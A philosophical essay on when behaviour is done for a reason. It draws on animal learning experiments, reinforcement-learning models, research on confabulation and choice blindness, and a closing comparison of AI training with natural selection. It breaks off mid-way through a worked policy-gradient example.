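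We may be able to predict behaviour very well without knowing what produced it. Okasha criticises Nagel for confusing what makes a process goal-directed with how people can tell that it is, and Dennett's critics can make a similar complaint. As *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* points out, facts about what an animal thinks could not help to explain its behaviour if they were only facts about its behaviour. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. We could predict its replies by treating it as a thoughtful person, but it would not be thinking about any of them. Dennett can answer that the table would have to be too large to exist. With that answer he can defend the intentional stance as a practical guide, but he also concedes that what goes on inside the machine matters.

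Part of the difficulty is that "reason" can mean either what explains a behaviour or the agent's own reason for it. There is a reason why a cuckoo chick pushes its host's eggs out of the nest, just as there is a reason why a heart has valves, but the chick doesn't act for that reason. Dennett calls such reasons free-floating rationales. We can accept his account of them and still ask when a reason belongs to the agent.

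### The act has to come from the reason

Most philosophers answer that the agent must base the act on the reason, not merely act in a way that fits it. Donald Davidson pointed out in 1963 that someone can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without performing it for that reason. Suppose the woman knows about the sparks but puts on the goggles only because her foreman is watching. Her knowledge would justify wearing them, but it isn't why she wears them. Process rationality, in Kacelnik's sense, also requires the agent to act on the reason. The blink fits a good reason, that dust hurts the eyes, but she doesn't base it on one.

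A reason can cause an agent's behaviour even though the agent didn't act for that reason. In Davidson's example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that he could be if he loosened his grip. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, and they would have justified it from a selfish point of view, but he didn't let go for that reason. Philosophers usually require the reason to cause the act "in the right way", but they have never agreed on what that way is.

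Fred Dretske gives part of the answer in *Minimal rationality* (2006), where he counts behaviour as minimally rational only if what the agent thinks explains what it does. The thinking may be poor, so someone who carries a lucky coin to ward off lightning is being minimally rational. A blink doesn't qualify, even if it is perfectly timed, because the agent's thinking doesn't explain it.

It is hard to say how the content of a thought can explain anything. When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the glass would have broken whatever her words meant. Similarly, a belief is presumably a state of the brain, and it might move muscles by its electrical properties alone. In that case, what the belief is about would make no difference.

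Dretske's solution, in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, depends on separating two kinds of cause. *The Nature of Consciousness* illustrates them with a thermostat. A fall in temperature explains why the furnace comes on now, and Dretske calls this the triggering cause. The way someone designed and wired the thermostat explains why a fall in temperature turns on the furnace at all, when it might have opened the garage door. This is the structuring cause. Dretske thinks that content matters as a structuring cause, and that it acquires this role through learning. One of his examples is a jay that learns not to eat monarch butterflies:

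1. Some state of the young jay's brain occurs when it sees an orange and black butterfly. At first the state does not make the jay avoid anything.
2. The jay eats a monarch, which is poisonous, and vomits.
3. Learning connects the state to turning away, so the jay avoids the next such butterfly it sees.

If the state had indicated green caterpillars instead, the jay's illness would not have connected the state to turning away. So what the state indicates helps explain why it now controls the jay's behaviour.

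The blink seems to have a similar history. A signal in the nervous system indicates that something is approaching the eye, and selection favoured animals in which that signal closes the lid. But Dretske denies that this gives the signal's content the same role, using an argument from Sober. Suppose a school admits to one class only children who can already read. The admissions rule explains why everyone in the class can read, but not why Anna, one of the pupils, can read, because she would have been able to without the rule. Similarly, selection explains why the population consists of animals that blink, but a particular woman blinks because of her genes and development, which would have given her the reflex even if nothing had ever flown at her face. The jay, by contrast, avoids monarchs because of what happened when it ate one itself.

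The philosopher Karen Neander disputed Sober's comparison with the school, arguing that selection does more than admit or reject finished candidates. By making some genes common, it changes which new combinations are likely to arise in later generations, and an eyelid reflex takes many such steps to evolve. If she is right, selection helps explain why an individual blinks, and the contrast with learning is less sharp than Dretske needs. Some contrast remains, though, because the woman's reflex was not shaped by what the signal has indicated during her own life. The same contrast will matter for artificial agents, whose training has something in common with both selection and learning.

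Learning may also be too low a standard. Millikan imagines that somebody smiles whenever you blink, until you blink more often. Your blinking has gained the purpose of producing smiles, but you don't blink because you think of the smiles, even unconsciously. She concludes that learning to respond to a stimulus in a certain way does not by itself produce thought. Dretske's account, however, seems to count such a response as made for a reason, if whatever triggers it came to do so because of what it indicated.

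The goggles example raises the opposite difficulty, because the woman may never have used a grinder before. She has read that grinders throw sparks, she knows from swimming that goggles keep things out of her eyes, and she puts the two together. No past success connected these beliefs to reaching for the goggles. Dretske can say that she learned each belief, but their content guides her only because she can combine them, and the jay example doesn't explain that ability.

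### Between a reflex and a plan

In Millikan's own account, an animal has what she calls intentional purposes if it achieves its biological purposes by making and using inner representations of its surroundings or its goals. Her model is the dance that honeybees use to direct one another to nectar. When the dancer turns the line of her dance, the direction in which the others fly changes accordingly. The dance is therefore a sort of map, but it is outside the bees that use it. An animal that contained such a map, along with the mechanisms that draw and read it, would have a primitive thought.

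Such a thought would still be very different from the woman's. The dance shows where the nectar is and where to fly, and it cannot do one without the other. The woman's belief that the grinder throws sparks doesn't make her do anything until she combines it with a desire, and a different desire might lead her to light a fire with the sparks. Human thought also contains negation. A cell in a frog's eye fires when a fly passes, and we could translate the signal as "there's a fly here" or as "snap here". Millikan rejects both translations because the frog has no contrasting signal for "there's no fly here" or "there's a cat here". She thinks there are many possibilities between the frog and the woman, and that researchers should describe the system each animal uses instead of looking for an English sentence to match it.

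Ruth Millikan describes rationality as an ability "to make trials and errors in one's head", in a 2006 essay quoted in Springle's *Commentary on Ruth Millikan's 'The Origin of Declarative Thought'*. Some animals may be able to do this with what they perceive, as when a squirrel looks over several routes to a bird feeder before it jumps. Millikan thinks only humans can also do it with facts they don't perceive, by noticing that two supposed facts contradict each other and correcting one. She suggests that this ability is connected with our interest in facts that have no practical use. Springle doubts that this interest is unique to humans, since other animals also explore new places and learn where to find things they may never need.

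Dennett proposed his own ladder, which *Some different ways to think* summarises. Selection alone shapes the behaviour of Darwinian creatures. Skinnerian creatures also learn from reward and punishment, Popperian creatures can try things out in their heads, and Gregorian creatures learn from their culture. The woman is all four at once. She blinks as a Darwinian creature, would blink for smiles as a Skinnerian one, foresees the sparks as a Popperian one and, as a Gregorian one, uses goggles that other people invented.

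José Luis Bermúdez's *Thinking Without Words* (2003) distinguishes three levels of rationality by the choice open to the animal. At the lowest level, where the blink belongs, the animal has a fixed response, so we can only ask whether that response is a good one to have. At the next level, the animal has alternatives but doesn't consider their consequences. It may see a rival as something to fight or something to flee from, and act on what it sees. At the highest level, where the goggles belong, it chooses an action because of what it takes the consequences to be. Bermúdez thinks an animal without language can do this, and can also manage a simple substitute for negation by treating a predator's absence as the opposite of its presence.

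An animal might reach the highest level in some situations and not in others. The philosopher Susan Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, argues that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", where they have reasons of their own that they cannot use elsewhere. For example, the psychologist Sarah Boysen had chimpanzees point at one of two dishes of sweets, then gave that dish to another chimpanzee. They kept pointing at the larger amount and so kept getting the smaller one. But when Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals, which the chimpanzees had learned to read, they pointed at the smaller number, so they could act on the rule only when there was no food in front of them.

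According to Hurley, a reason belongs to the agent only if the agent can make mistakes about it, and can pursue the same end by different means and use the same means for different ends. The agent need not be able to apply what it knows to every subject. This standard seems sensible, because people also fail to use in one part of their lives what they know in another, and we don't conclude that they never act for reasons.

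### Making the reward worthless

If an animal acts because of the consequences it expects, as at Bermúdez's highest level, it should stop when it no longer wants them. Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed if it depends on what result the agent currently expects and how much the agent currently values that result. They test for this with outcome devaluation. They train an animal to perform an action for a reward, make that reward worthless to the animal in a separate setting, and then see whether it still performs the action.

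In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson, psychologists at Cambridge, trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind free. They then took the lever away and gave some rats the earned pellets followed by an injection that made them ill, until the rats refused to eat those pellets. They put other rats off the free pellets in the same way. Finally, they brought back the lever but gave no food. The rats that had gone off the earned pellets pressed it less than the others.

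The last stage contained no food because, if pressing had still produced the pellets, the rats could have learned from scratch that it now led to something nasty. Without food, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing produced these pellets and that these pellets were disgusting. An older theory held that rewards merely strengthen the connection between seeing a lever and pressing it. A rat with only that connection would have gone on pressing as before, because the connection contains no information about pellets.

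In 1996, Dickinson and other colleagues addressed the possibility that the sight of the lever had simply reminded the rats of pellets and so put them off. They trained rats to push a pole one way for one food and the other way for another, then made one of the foods worthless. The rats pushed less often in the direction that had produced that food. Both actions used the same pole, so a general dislike of the pole could not explain the difference.

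More training can remove this sensitivity. In 1982 Adams compared rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing a lever with rats that had earned 500. After he put both groups off the pellets, the first group pressed less, but the second pressed about as much as rats that still liked them. Their pressing had become a habit, meaning that the situation triggered it regardless of what the result was now worth to them. Dickinson suggested that a well-practised rat presses so steadily that it no longer experiences getting less food when it presses less. This fits his finding that rats form habits sooner when the lever delivers food only after some time has passed, so that pressing faster brings little extra food, than when it delivers food after a number of presses.

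Extra training has a less dependable effect in people. In 2018 the psychologist Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which they tried and failed to produce habits this way.

The woman's use of goggles should pass the test, but her blink should not. If she learns that a new cutting tool throws no sparks, she can leave the goggles in the drawer without having to practise doing so. Reflexes don't adjust so easily to new information. Charles Darwin once put his face against the thick glass in front of a puff adder at London Zoo, determined not to move if it struck. When it did, he jumped back a yard or two, though he knew it couldn't reach him.

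After years in the workshop, she might put on goggles before picking up any tool, including a paintbrush. That act would fail the test, but it would still have some connection to a reason if she had formed the habit deliberately, as Selten did with his umbrella. The rats that earned 500 pellets never decided to form a habit. They show that an agent can learn a behaviour in its own lifetime, perform it at first for the sake of a result, and later perform it without that aim. That counts against the view that learning is enough for acting on a reason. Dretske's structuring cause explains how the pressing arose, but the experiment concerns what sustains it now.

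### Stored values and models

Computer scientists draw a similar distinction between model-free and model-based agents. A model-free agent stores a value for each action, based on how well the action has turned out before. A model-based agent stores what each action leads to, and uses this to work out the action's value when it has to choose.

Suppose that a rat can go through a left door to a room with pellets, worth 10 to it, or through a right door to a room with grain, worth 6. A model-free rat adjusts the value of a door after each trip by a quarter of the difference between what it got and what it expected:

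new value = old value + ¼ × (reward − old value).

After many trips, the left door has a value of about 10 and the right door about 6. The experimenter now puts the rat straight into the left room, without using the door, and makes the pellets there worthless to it. When the model-free rat returns to the start, it still chooses the left door, because the door's value changes only when the rat goes through it. The first trip lowers that value to 7.5 and the second to about 5.6, so the rat switches to the right door on the third. A model-based rat calculates that the left door leads to the left room, where the pellets are now worth nothing, and chooses the right door on its first trip.

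Model-based choice is about the simplest precise version of Millikan's trials in one's head, but an agent can pass the devaluation test without it. Suppose a third rat stores only that the left door ends in pellets and the right door in grain, and multiplies this by what each food is now worth. It will also go right at once when the pellets become worthless. To tell it apart from the model-based rat, the experimenter can leave the pellets' value unchanged, swap the foods between the rooms, and show each rat the change by placing it directly in each room. The model-based rat works out that the right door now leads to pellets. The third rat still goes left, because it has stored where each door ends but not the steps on the way. Its choice depends on what it expects and wants, so it meets the definition of goal-directed behaviour, but it can't revise its expectation without making the trip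 from the door to the food.

People seem to mix the methods. In 2011, the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw and colleagues gave volunteers a two-step gambling task and found that the volunteers' choices reflected both stored values and a model of where each first choice usually led. Even the woman with the goggles probably relies on stored values for much of what she does in the workshop, and works out consequences only when something is new or important.

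### Clever behaviour and the digger wasp

Skilful behaviour can come from a system that does only one thing. Cosmides and Tooby, in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, call a system's ability to solve a fixed set of problems dedicated intelligence, and its ability to improvise solutions to new ones improvisational intelligence. A desert ant that has wandered far for food walks home in a straight line because it tracks the direction and distance of every stretch it has walked. A male mouse often kills pups that are not his own, but mating starts a timer in his nervous system that counts off the days of a typical pregnancy. He stops killing a few days before his own pups could be born, so he spares them without having to know that they are his.

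The woman with the goggles is improvising when she uses what happens to be true of this grinder and this workshop. Cosmides and Tooby think such intelligence is hard to evolve, and may require many dedicated systems and a way to track where each piece of temporary information applies. Their distinction doesn't quite match the one between reflexes and reasons, because the ant uses an inner representation, in Millikan's sense, for only one kind of task. Its record of its journey brings it home from places where it has never been. But if an experimenter moves it some way to the side, it walks in the old direction to where the nest would have been.

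For decades, philosophers' favourite example of cleverness without understanding was a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. She drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside as if to check the burrow, and comes out to pull the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes inside again. In the popular version, which the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, she did this forty times without ever pulling the cricket straight in. Dennett used the story for some thirty years, and Millikan repeated it as evidence that the wasp doesn't understand the purpose of her activity.

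Keijzer's *The Sphex story* (2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who reported forty repetitions in 1879. But Fabre also tested a second colony of the same species, where the wasps took the cricket straight in after a few trials. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham saw a wasp do the same on the fifth trial. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although the book he seems to have relied on mentions it in the same paragraph as Fabre's. In the most thorough study, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps up to 15 times each. Twelve wasps repeated the visit every time, ten broke the pattern, five gave up looking for their prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

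Keijzer suggests that people keep telling the neat version of the wasp story partly because it is useful both to those who want to separate human minds from insect minds and to those who suspect that we are just more complicated wasps. It may also appeal to our automatic habit of sorting things into agents and non-agents, since the wasp seems to change from one to the other as we watch.

Even the wasps that repeated themselves may not have been behaving stupidly. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey and going back inside was almost certainly useful, because prey can easily get stuck when a wasp pulls it in backwards. Walter Teschner, who studied a related wasp in the 1950s, pointed out that some individuals use the visit to turn round. Other digger wasps are more flexible than the story suggests. The Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends found that females of one species look after several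 nests at once and inspect each one. When he changed the number of caterpillars in a nest, the wasp changed how many more she brought, and the effect of one inspection could last into the next day.

None of this proves that a digger wasp acts for reasons. A wasp that finally pulls the cricket in without going inside first may have worked out that the visit is unnecessary, or its urge to go inside may simply have weakened with repetition. We can't tell which from the number of repetitions. A better experiment would change what the visit achieves. If wasps go in to check that the prey won't get stuck, an experimenter could give them some burrows too wide for that to happen, and see whether they stop visiting those but still visit narrow ones.

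## Are people's motives the causes of their actions or explanations added afterwards?

Unlike a wasp that goes back into her burrow, people can usually say why they did something, but their explanations may not be correct. Suppose a man loses his temper when his wife comes home late. He says he is angry because she had promised to cook dinner. His sister says he is jealous of the colleague his wife was out with. A biologist says he is making sure that any children he raises are his own.

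Each explanation raises a different doubt about motives, and people often confuse these doubts. The biologist may not be describing one of the man's motives. If selection favoured men who reacted like this, an observer who knows about the advantage can easily mistake it for his motive. Jealousy may be a real feeling that makes him shout, even though the capacity for it evolved. He may have thought of the broken promise only after he started shouting.

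Different evidence would support each doubt. If the husband is trying to avoid raising another man's child, he should calm down on learning that his wife cannot have children. If he stays just as angry, the biologist has probably attributed a motive to him that he doesn't have. If he is angry because he is jealous, he should calm down on learning that the colleague was away that evening, even though there is still no dinner. If he would have been just as angry without any promise, but sincerely cites the promise as his reason, he has invented his motive.

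### What selection favoured and what people want

Biologists distinguish the immediate (or proximate) cause of behaviour from its evolutionary (or ultimate) explanation. The immediate causes of eating a slice of cake include receptors on the tongue, memories of earlier cakes and a desire for something sweet. The evolutionary explanation is that our ancestors were often short of calories, and those who liked sweet food got more calories and left more offspring. Selection explains why people have the desire that leads them to eat the cake, so neither explanation can replace the other.

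Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue in *The Past Explains the Present* that past conditions alone explain why an animal has the adaptations it has, and that its behaviour promotes fitness today only as far as the present resembles the past. They trace the confusion between an animal's goals and the "goal" of evolution, fitness, to our fondness for explaining things by goals. Selection looks a little like goal-seeking because it keeps whatever works, and some animals do have mechanisms that seek goals, so we easily suppose that the two goals must be the same.

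In a later essay, Tooby and Cosmides wrote that organisms are better thought of as "adaptation-executers" than as "fitness-maximizers". The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky took up the phrase in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*. His example is the taste for sugar and fat, which now leads people to ice cream. He says nobody deliberately maximising their fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving. The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* adds that if taste buds tracked fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

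We can sensibly say that a chess program is trying to win, even though it merely executes instructions, because it calculates how good its position would be after each move and chooses accordingly. People don't calculate how ordering dessert will affect their reproductive fitness, and many who know how to have more children choose not to. We therefore can't say on the same grounds that people are trying to maximise their fitness.

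Someone who wants cake can still be acting for a reason. She may compare three bakeries, and if she is allergic to nuts, she will change her order when she hears that the cake contains them. Selection explains only why she wants sweet things. Similarly, when someone angrily refuses an insulting offer in the ultimatum game, the anger can be both an evolved mechanism and the real cause of the refusal.

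### Hidden motives

The philosopher David Buller accused some evolutionary psychologists of confusing motives with evolutionary functions. In *Response to Buller*, Hagen reprints his essay and disputes it paragraph by paragraph. Buller criticised the work of Robin Baker and Mark Bellis, who found that women were more likely to have sex outside their relationship around ovulation. They interpreted a woman's desire for her lover as the conscious side of an unconscious motive to get better genes for her children. They also suggested that a man who "accidentally" slips out of a condom is following an unconscious program for reproducing.

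Buller thinks "in order to" causes much of the confusion, because it can introduce either an agent's own reason or, as with the cuckoo chick, only an evolutionary function. If I go to the freezer in order to get ice cream, getting ice cream is my own reason for going. A male lion that takes over a pride kills the cubs "in order to" make their mothers fertile again only in the sense that killing cubs had that effect in the past and so helped ancestral males reproduce.

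Buller also argues that people who unconsciously aimed to reproduce would be much better at it. Men would slip out of condoms more often than they do, and women would forget more of their pills. The simplest explanation for why they don't is that they have no such aim. Similarly, men who became jealous presumably kept their partners more often than men who didn't care. That would explain why the husband is capable of jealousy, but it gives us no reason to look for a further motive behind his jealousy.

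Hagen agrees that one cannot infer a motive from a function, but he denies that most of his colleagues do so. He also thinks Buller overlooks cases in which people have an ordinary motive without recognising it. For example, three jealous men might explain their anger differently: one by a broken promise to cook, another by a rule that women shouldn't be out at night, and only the third by jealousy. Hagen thinks it makes sense to say that such a man is unconsciously jealous, but nonsense to say that he unconsciously wants to increase his fitness.

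In their 2018 book *The Elephant in the Brain*, the writer Kevin Simler and the economist Robin Hanson argue that people constantly act from motives they don't admit to themselves, such as wanting status, allies or sexual partners. Others would think less of us if they saw these motives, and a person who sincerely believes her motives are noble is more convincing than a liar. Natural selection could therefore have favoured people who were unaware of such motives in themselves.

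Their chapter on medicine illustrates the argument. In the 1970s, researchers at the RAND Corporation randomly assigned American families to free medical care or to plans that covered only part of the cost. Families with free care used much more of it, but on average their health was hardly any better. Simler and Hanson also cite a survey in which only 8% of patients facing dangerous heart surgery were willing to pay $50 to learn the death rates at nearby hospitals. They conclude that we use medicine partly to show that we care about one another.

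The RAND result by itself is weak evidence about motives, because the families could not have known that the extra care would do them so little good. The survey is better evidence, since a patient who mainly wants to survive should want to see those death rates. But she may trust her doctor, or doubt that she could interpret the figures. Simler and Hanson avoid the mistake Buller describes, because they attribute ordinary social motives to people and not a wish for reproductive fitness. They still have to show that a person has the motive, and not merely that her behaviour would suit someone who had it. A better test would vary who is watching. If people pay for a relative's treatment to be seen to care, they should pay less when nobody will find out.

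### Reasons for choosing identical stockings

An experimenter can catch people inventing a motive only by knowing what really influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed many such experiments and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In the most famous one, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. From left to right, the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

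In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions that seemed unrelated. Some learned the pair "ocean–moon", which was meant to prompt the answer "Tide" when they were later asked to name a detergent. Such pairs raised the frequency of the intended answers from 10% to 20%. The students explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices using a general theory of what makes people choose things. In support, they reported that outsiders who only read a description of an experiment tended to name the same causes as the participants.

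These figures are weaker evidence against self-knowledge than they seem. An even split would have given each pair of stockings 13 of the 52 choices, and the two on the right received about 16 and 21. Position therefore need not have changed the choices of more than 11 people, so most of the shoppers who denied its influence may have been right. Similarly, if the word pairs raised the frequency of an answer by ten percentage points, nine students in ten could truthfully have said that the words made no difference to them. Other psychologists reanalysed one of the experiments Nisbett and Wilson relied on and found signs that the participants had some access to what had influenced them.

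Stafford (2020), in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, points out that the shoppers faced an impossible question. Someone asked by a psychologist to choose the best of four identical things may reasonably give a weak answer and stand by it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misunderstood what introspection ought to reveal in this case. A shopper might, for instance, handle the pairs from left to right and find that the last one feels softest. If she says she took it because it felt softest, she has given her reason correctly. She doesn't know why it felt softest, but people seldom know why they have the impressions they do.

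### A shovel for the chicken shed

Michael Gazzaniga's studies of split-brain patients provide a clearer case of confabulation, a sincere but false account of why one acted. Surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the halves of these patients' brains to relieve severe epilepsy. After this surgery, each half receives visual information only from the opposite side of where the patient is looking, and mainly controls the hand on that opposite side. The left half usually controls speech.

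In the 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a teenage patient known as P.S. a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, and asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel, presumably for the snow. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half of his brain that was speaking had not seen the snow, but he gave a reason for choosing the shovel instead of saying he didn't know.

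We can be confident that this explanation was false, because the experimenters knew what each half of the brain had seen. But Stafford objects that such cases cannot show that confabulation is common in ordinary thought. P.S. lacked the connection that would normally have let the speaking half find out about the snow.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, reported a similar result in people with intact brains. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and sometimes asked for the reasons. For three of the pairs, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed about 13% of these switches at the time. The total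 rises to about a quarter if it includes switches that participants said afterwards they had suspected.

The researchers call this effect choice blindness. Participants who missed a switch explained why they had preferred the face they had actually rejected. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none. According to the British Psychological Society, these explanations were as emotional, detailed and confident as those for real choices, and interviews afterwards suggested that participants had not simply been too shy to mention the switch. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) compared the wording of the two sets of explanations and found very few differences. The group later repeated the trick with jam and tea in a supermarket. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches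 overall, and no more than half even for jams as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

Fluency and confidence are therefore poor evidence that an explanation is true, and this also applies to the explanations language models give. However, choice blindness doesn't show that people's explanations of their real choices are false. The man who praised the earrings may have chosen the other woman for her smile, and could have said so if he had been holding her photograph. The experimenter asked him about a different face, and he looked for reasons to like that one. His answer shows that people can make up reasons when asked, but it doesn't show how often they need to when explaining choices they really made.

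All these experiments also concern quick choices with little at stake. Suppose instead that a woman spends a month comparing mortgages, writes down the interest rates and takes the cheapest. She can't have invented that reason afterwards, because it was on paper before she signed. She would probably notice if the bank switched the contracts, and she would have gone to another bank if its rate had been lower. Something she doesn't know about, such as the order in which a website listed the banks, may have determined which offers she looked at, but her reason still explains why she took this mortgage and not the others on her list.

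Psychologists can get a similar record by asking people to think aloud while they solve a problem. This is more reliable than asking them later, when they tend to forget some steps and make up others, but the researcher still has to check that talking doesn't change how they solve the problem. For deliberate choices, then, the evidence gives us reason to distrust explanations that people give only when asked afterwards, but it doesn't support the general claim that people act first and find their motives later.

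### Learning from what one has done

People sometimes go further than inventing a reason and start to believe it. In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm had people rate household goods, choose one of two to keep, and then rate them again. Ratings rose for the chosen item and fell for the rejected one. But the choice also reflects which item the person already slightly preferred, so this result alone does not show that choosing changed anyone's mind. In 2010, Tali Sharot and colleagues avoided the problem by tricking people into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, when the experimenters had assigned one at random. People still came to like the assigned destination a little more.

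After acting, people work out the beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational, and then often adopt them. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, calls this rationalisation and asks why natural selection would leave us with it. He argues that instincts, habits and social norms often guide behaviour well without using beliefs, and that rationalisation could put the information in them into a form that reasoning can use. If actions came only from good reasoning or from mistakes, rationalisation would be harmful, because it could only turn mistakes into false beliefs.

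For example, an infant crawls to the edge of a drop and pulls back by instinct, not yet believing that heights are dangerous. If it then explains its behaviour by supposing that they are, the explanation is false but the new belief is true, and will be useful in situations for which the infant has no instinct. Cushman calls such explanations useful fictions. Norms can also lead to them. In Fiji, a taboo keeps pregnant and nursing women from eating certain kinds of seafood, most of which are toxic. A mother who had only been conforming might conclude that she avoided the food because it is dangerous, and then also keep it from her baby and from sick people.

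It is harder to see what people could learn by explaining their habits, because the experience that formed a habit should also have informed their beliefs. Cushman answers that they may have forgotten the details of that experience or never noticed them. A tennis player who habitually rushes to the net after her serve may also discover a tactic by asking herself why she does it, and then use it deliberately in other situations.

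He compares rationalisation to Bayesian inference, which revises the probability of a belief in the light of evidence. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that an unfamiliar snake is dangerous, and then finds herself recoiling from it. If she recoils from 80% of dangerous animals and 5% of harmless ones, the probability that the snake is dangerous rises to

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 64%.

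If an experimenter had made her jump at random, she would have been as likely to jump at a harmless snake as at a dangerous one, so the probability should stay at 10%.

This difference matters for a dispute about the evidence. Stafford notes that the largest effect Sharot's team reported was a shift of about 0.07 on a six-point scale, or roughly 1%, and that Brehm's was about 0.9 on an eight-point scale, neither of which is a gross error. Cushman replies that we should expect small effects when experimenters arrange choices that people can learn nothing from. Someone in a travel agency who feels strongly drawn to Greece, and tries to work out why, might learn much more.

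The reply is reasonable, but the theory still needs positive evidence. Other commentators asked for signs that people who rationalise more later plan better, or that people plan worse when they can't rationalise. It is also not enough for instincts and habits to be useful on the whole, because rationalising a crude reaction can produce a false belief. A man who feels uneasy around foreigners, for example, may conclude that foreigners are dishonest and then apply that belief everywhere.

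Cushman accepts that much rationalisation is self-serving, and says that nobody yet knows whether it shares a mechanism with the kind that improves reasoning. He also accepts that reasoning can change habits, as well as habits shaping reasoning. Someone who habitually orders cake but has good reasons to order only tea could either find an excuse for the cake or change the habit. To benefit, she needs a way to judge whether her habit or her reasoning is the better guide. Several commentators, including Dennett, asked whether people really reason from beliefs and desires or only talk as if they did. Cushman answers that experiments such as Daw's gambling task show people choosing by using a model of their actions' consequences, which a thermostat does not have.

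### Reasons for other people

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think that reasoning evolved mainly to help people justify themselves to others, persuade them, and judge the justifications and arguments they give in return. On this view, finding reasons for what one has already done or decided is a normal use of reasoning, not a failure of it. Their view would also explain why people tend to look for arguments on their own side and are easily satisfied with them, since a speaker only needs an argument that will convince her listeners, and they will point out its faults.

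Listeners do seem to be more critical. About 10% of people solve the abstract version of the Wason selection task alone, but in one experiment about 70% of groups solved it after discussion. In 2016, Mercier worked with Johansson, Hall and Emmanuel Trouche on two experiments that adapted the choice-blindness trick. Participants gave arguments for their answers to reasoning problems and then evaluated arguments presented as other people's, one of which was their own. Among those who didn't notice, 56% in one experiment and 58% in the other rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it when their answer had been wrong.

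The results fit Mercier and Sperber's theory well, but they concern how people reason now. Reasoning could have evolved for private planning and still work better with other people. People also use reasoning when there is nobody to persuade, as when the woman in the workshop worked out that she needed goggles. Cushman thinks persuasion probably explains part of rationalisation and his own account may explain another part. Knowing why reasoning evolved wouldn't settle whether a particular reason moved someone to act.

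Giving someone a reason can even make it a cause of later behaviour. The husband may have mentioned the broken promise only because it sounded better than jealousy. If his wife answers that she rang at noon to say she wouldn't be cooking, he must drop the complaint or find a better one. If she cooks the next evening and then goes out with the same colleague, he can hardly object without admitting that dinner wasn't what had upset him. He may keep quiet because of the reason he gave the night before, even if it was untrue when he gave it.

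## Does training an AI resemble natural selection?

The biologist who said the jealous husband was making sure of his paternity confused what selection favoured with what the man wanted. People could just as easily say that an AI system wants a high score because its training favoured high scores. Whether that is the same mistake depends on how training works and how closely it resembles selection.

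Developers usually train a language model in stages. In the first, called pre-training, the model learns to predict text. The resulting model continues text but doesn't necessarily answer questions. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), it may respond to one quiz question with another, because quiz questions usually follow one another in its training data. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, on people's choices between pairs of its own answers, and finally on tasks where a program can check the result, such as writing code that has to pass tests. This last stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the training program gives each action a numerical reward, and actions with high rewards become more likely.

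| | Natural selection | Pre-training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Inherited traits across a population | The texts that one system has to continue | The actions that one system tries |
| What lasts | Traits whose bearers leave more offspring | Parameter values that make the actual text probable | Parameter values that make well-rewarded actions probable |
| Information behind each step | Who survived and reproduced | The right continuation, and how each parameter affects its probability | The reward, and how each parameter affects the probability of the action |
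| Does the individual change? | No, but later generations differ | Yes | Yes |

In all three cases, something persists because of its effects, or those of earlier things like it. The philosopher Patrick Butlin builds on this parallel in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022). He argues that learning, like selection, can give part of a system a function, so that what the part does explains why it is there.

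### One step of reinforcement learning

Imagine a robot that can only go left or right. It has a single parameter, θ, and goes right with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)).

At first θ is 0, so the robot goes each way half the time. After every trip the training program changes θ by

step size × reward × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken.

The gradient measures how quickly the logarithm of that action's probability rises as θ rises. It is 1 − p for going right and −p for going left. In this example, the step size is 1, and the reward is 1 for going right and 0 for going left. If the robot goes right on its first trip, θ rises by 1 × 1 × 0.5, from 0 to 0.5, and the probability of going right rises to 62%. Two more trips to the right raise it to 71% and then 76%. A trip to the left leaves θ unchanged, because the program multiplies the step by a reward of 0.

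The robot goes right with probability p and left with probability 1 − p, so the average change in θ is

p(1 − p) × (reward for right − reward for left) = p × (reward for right − average reward).

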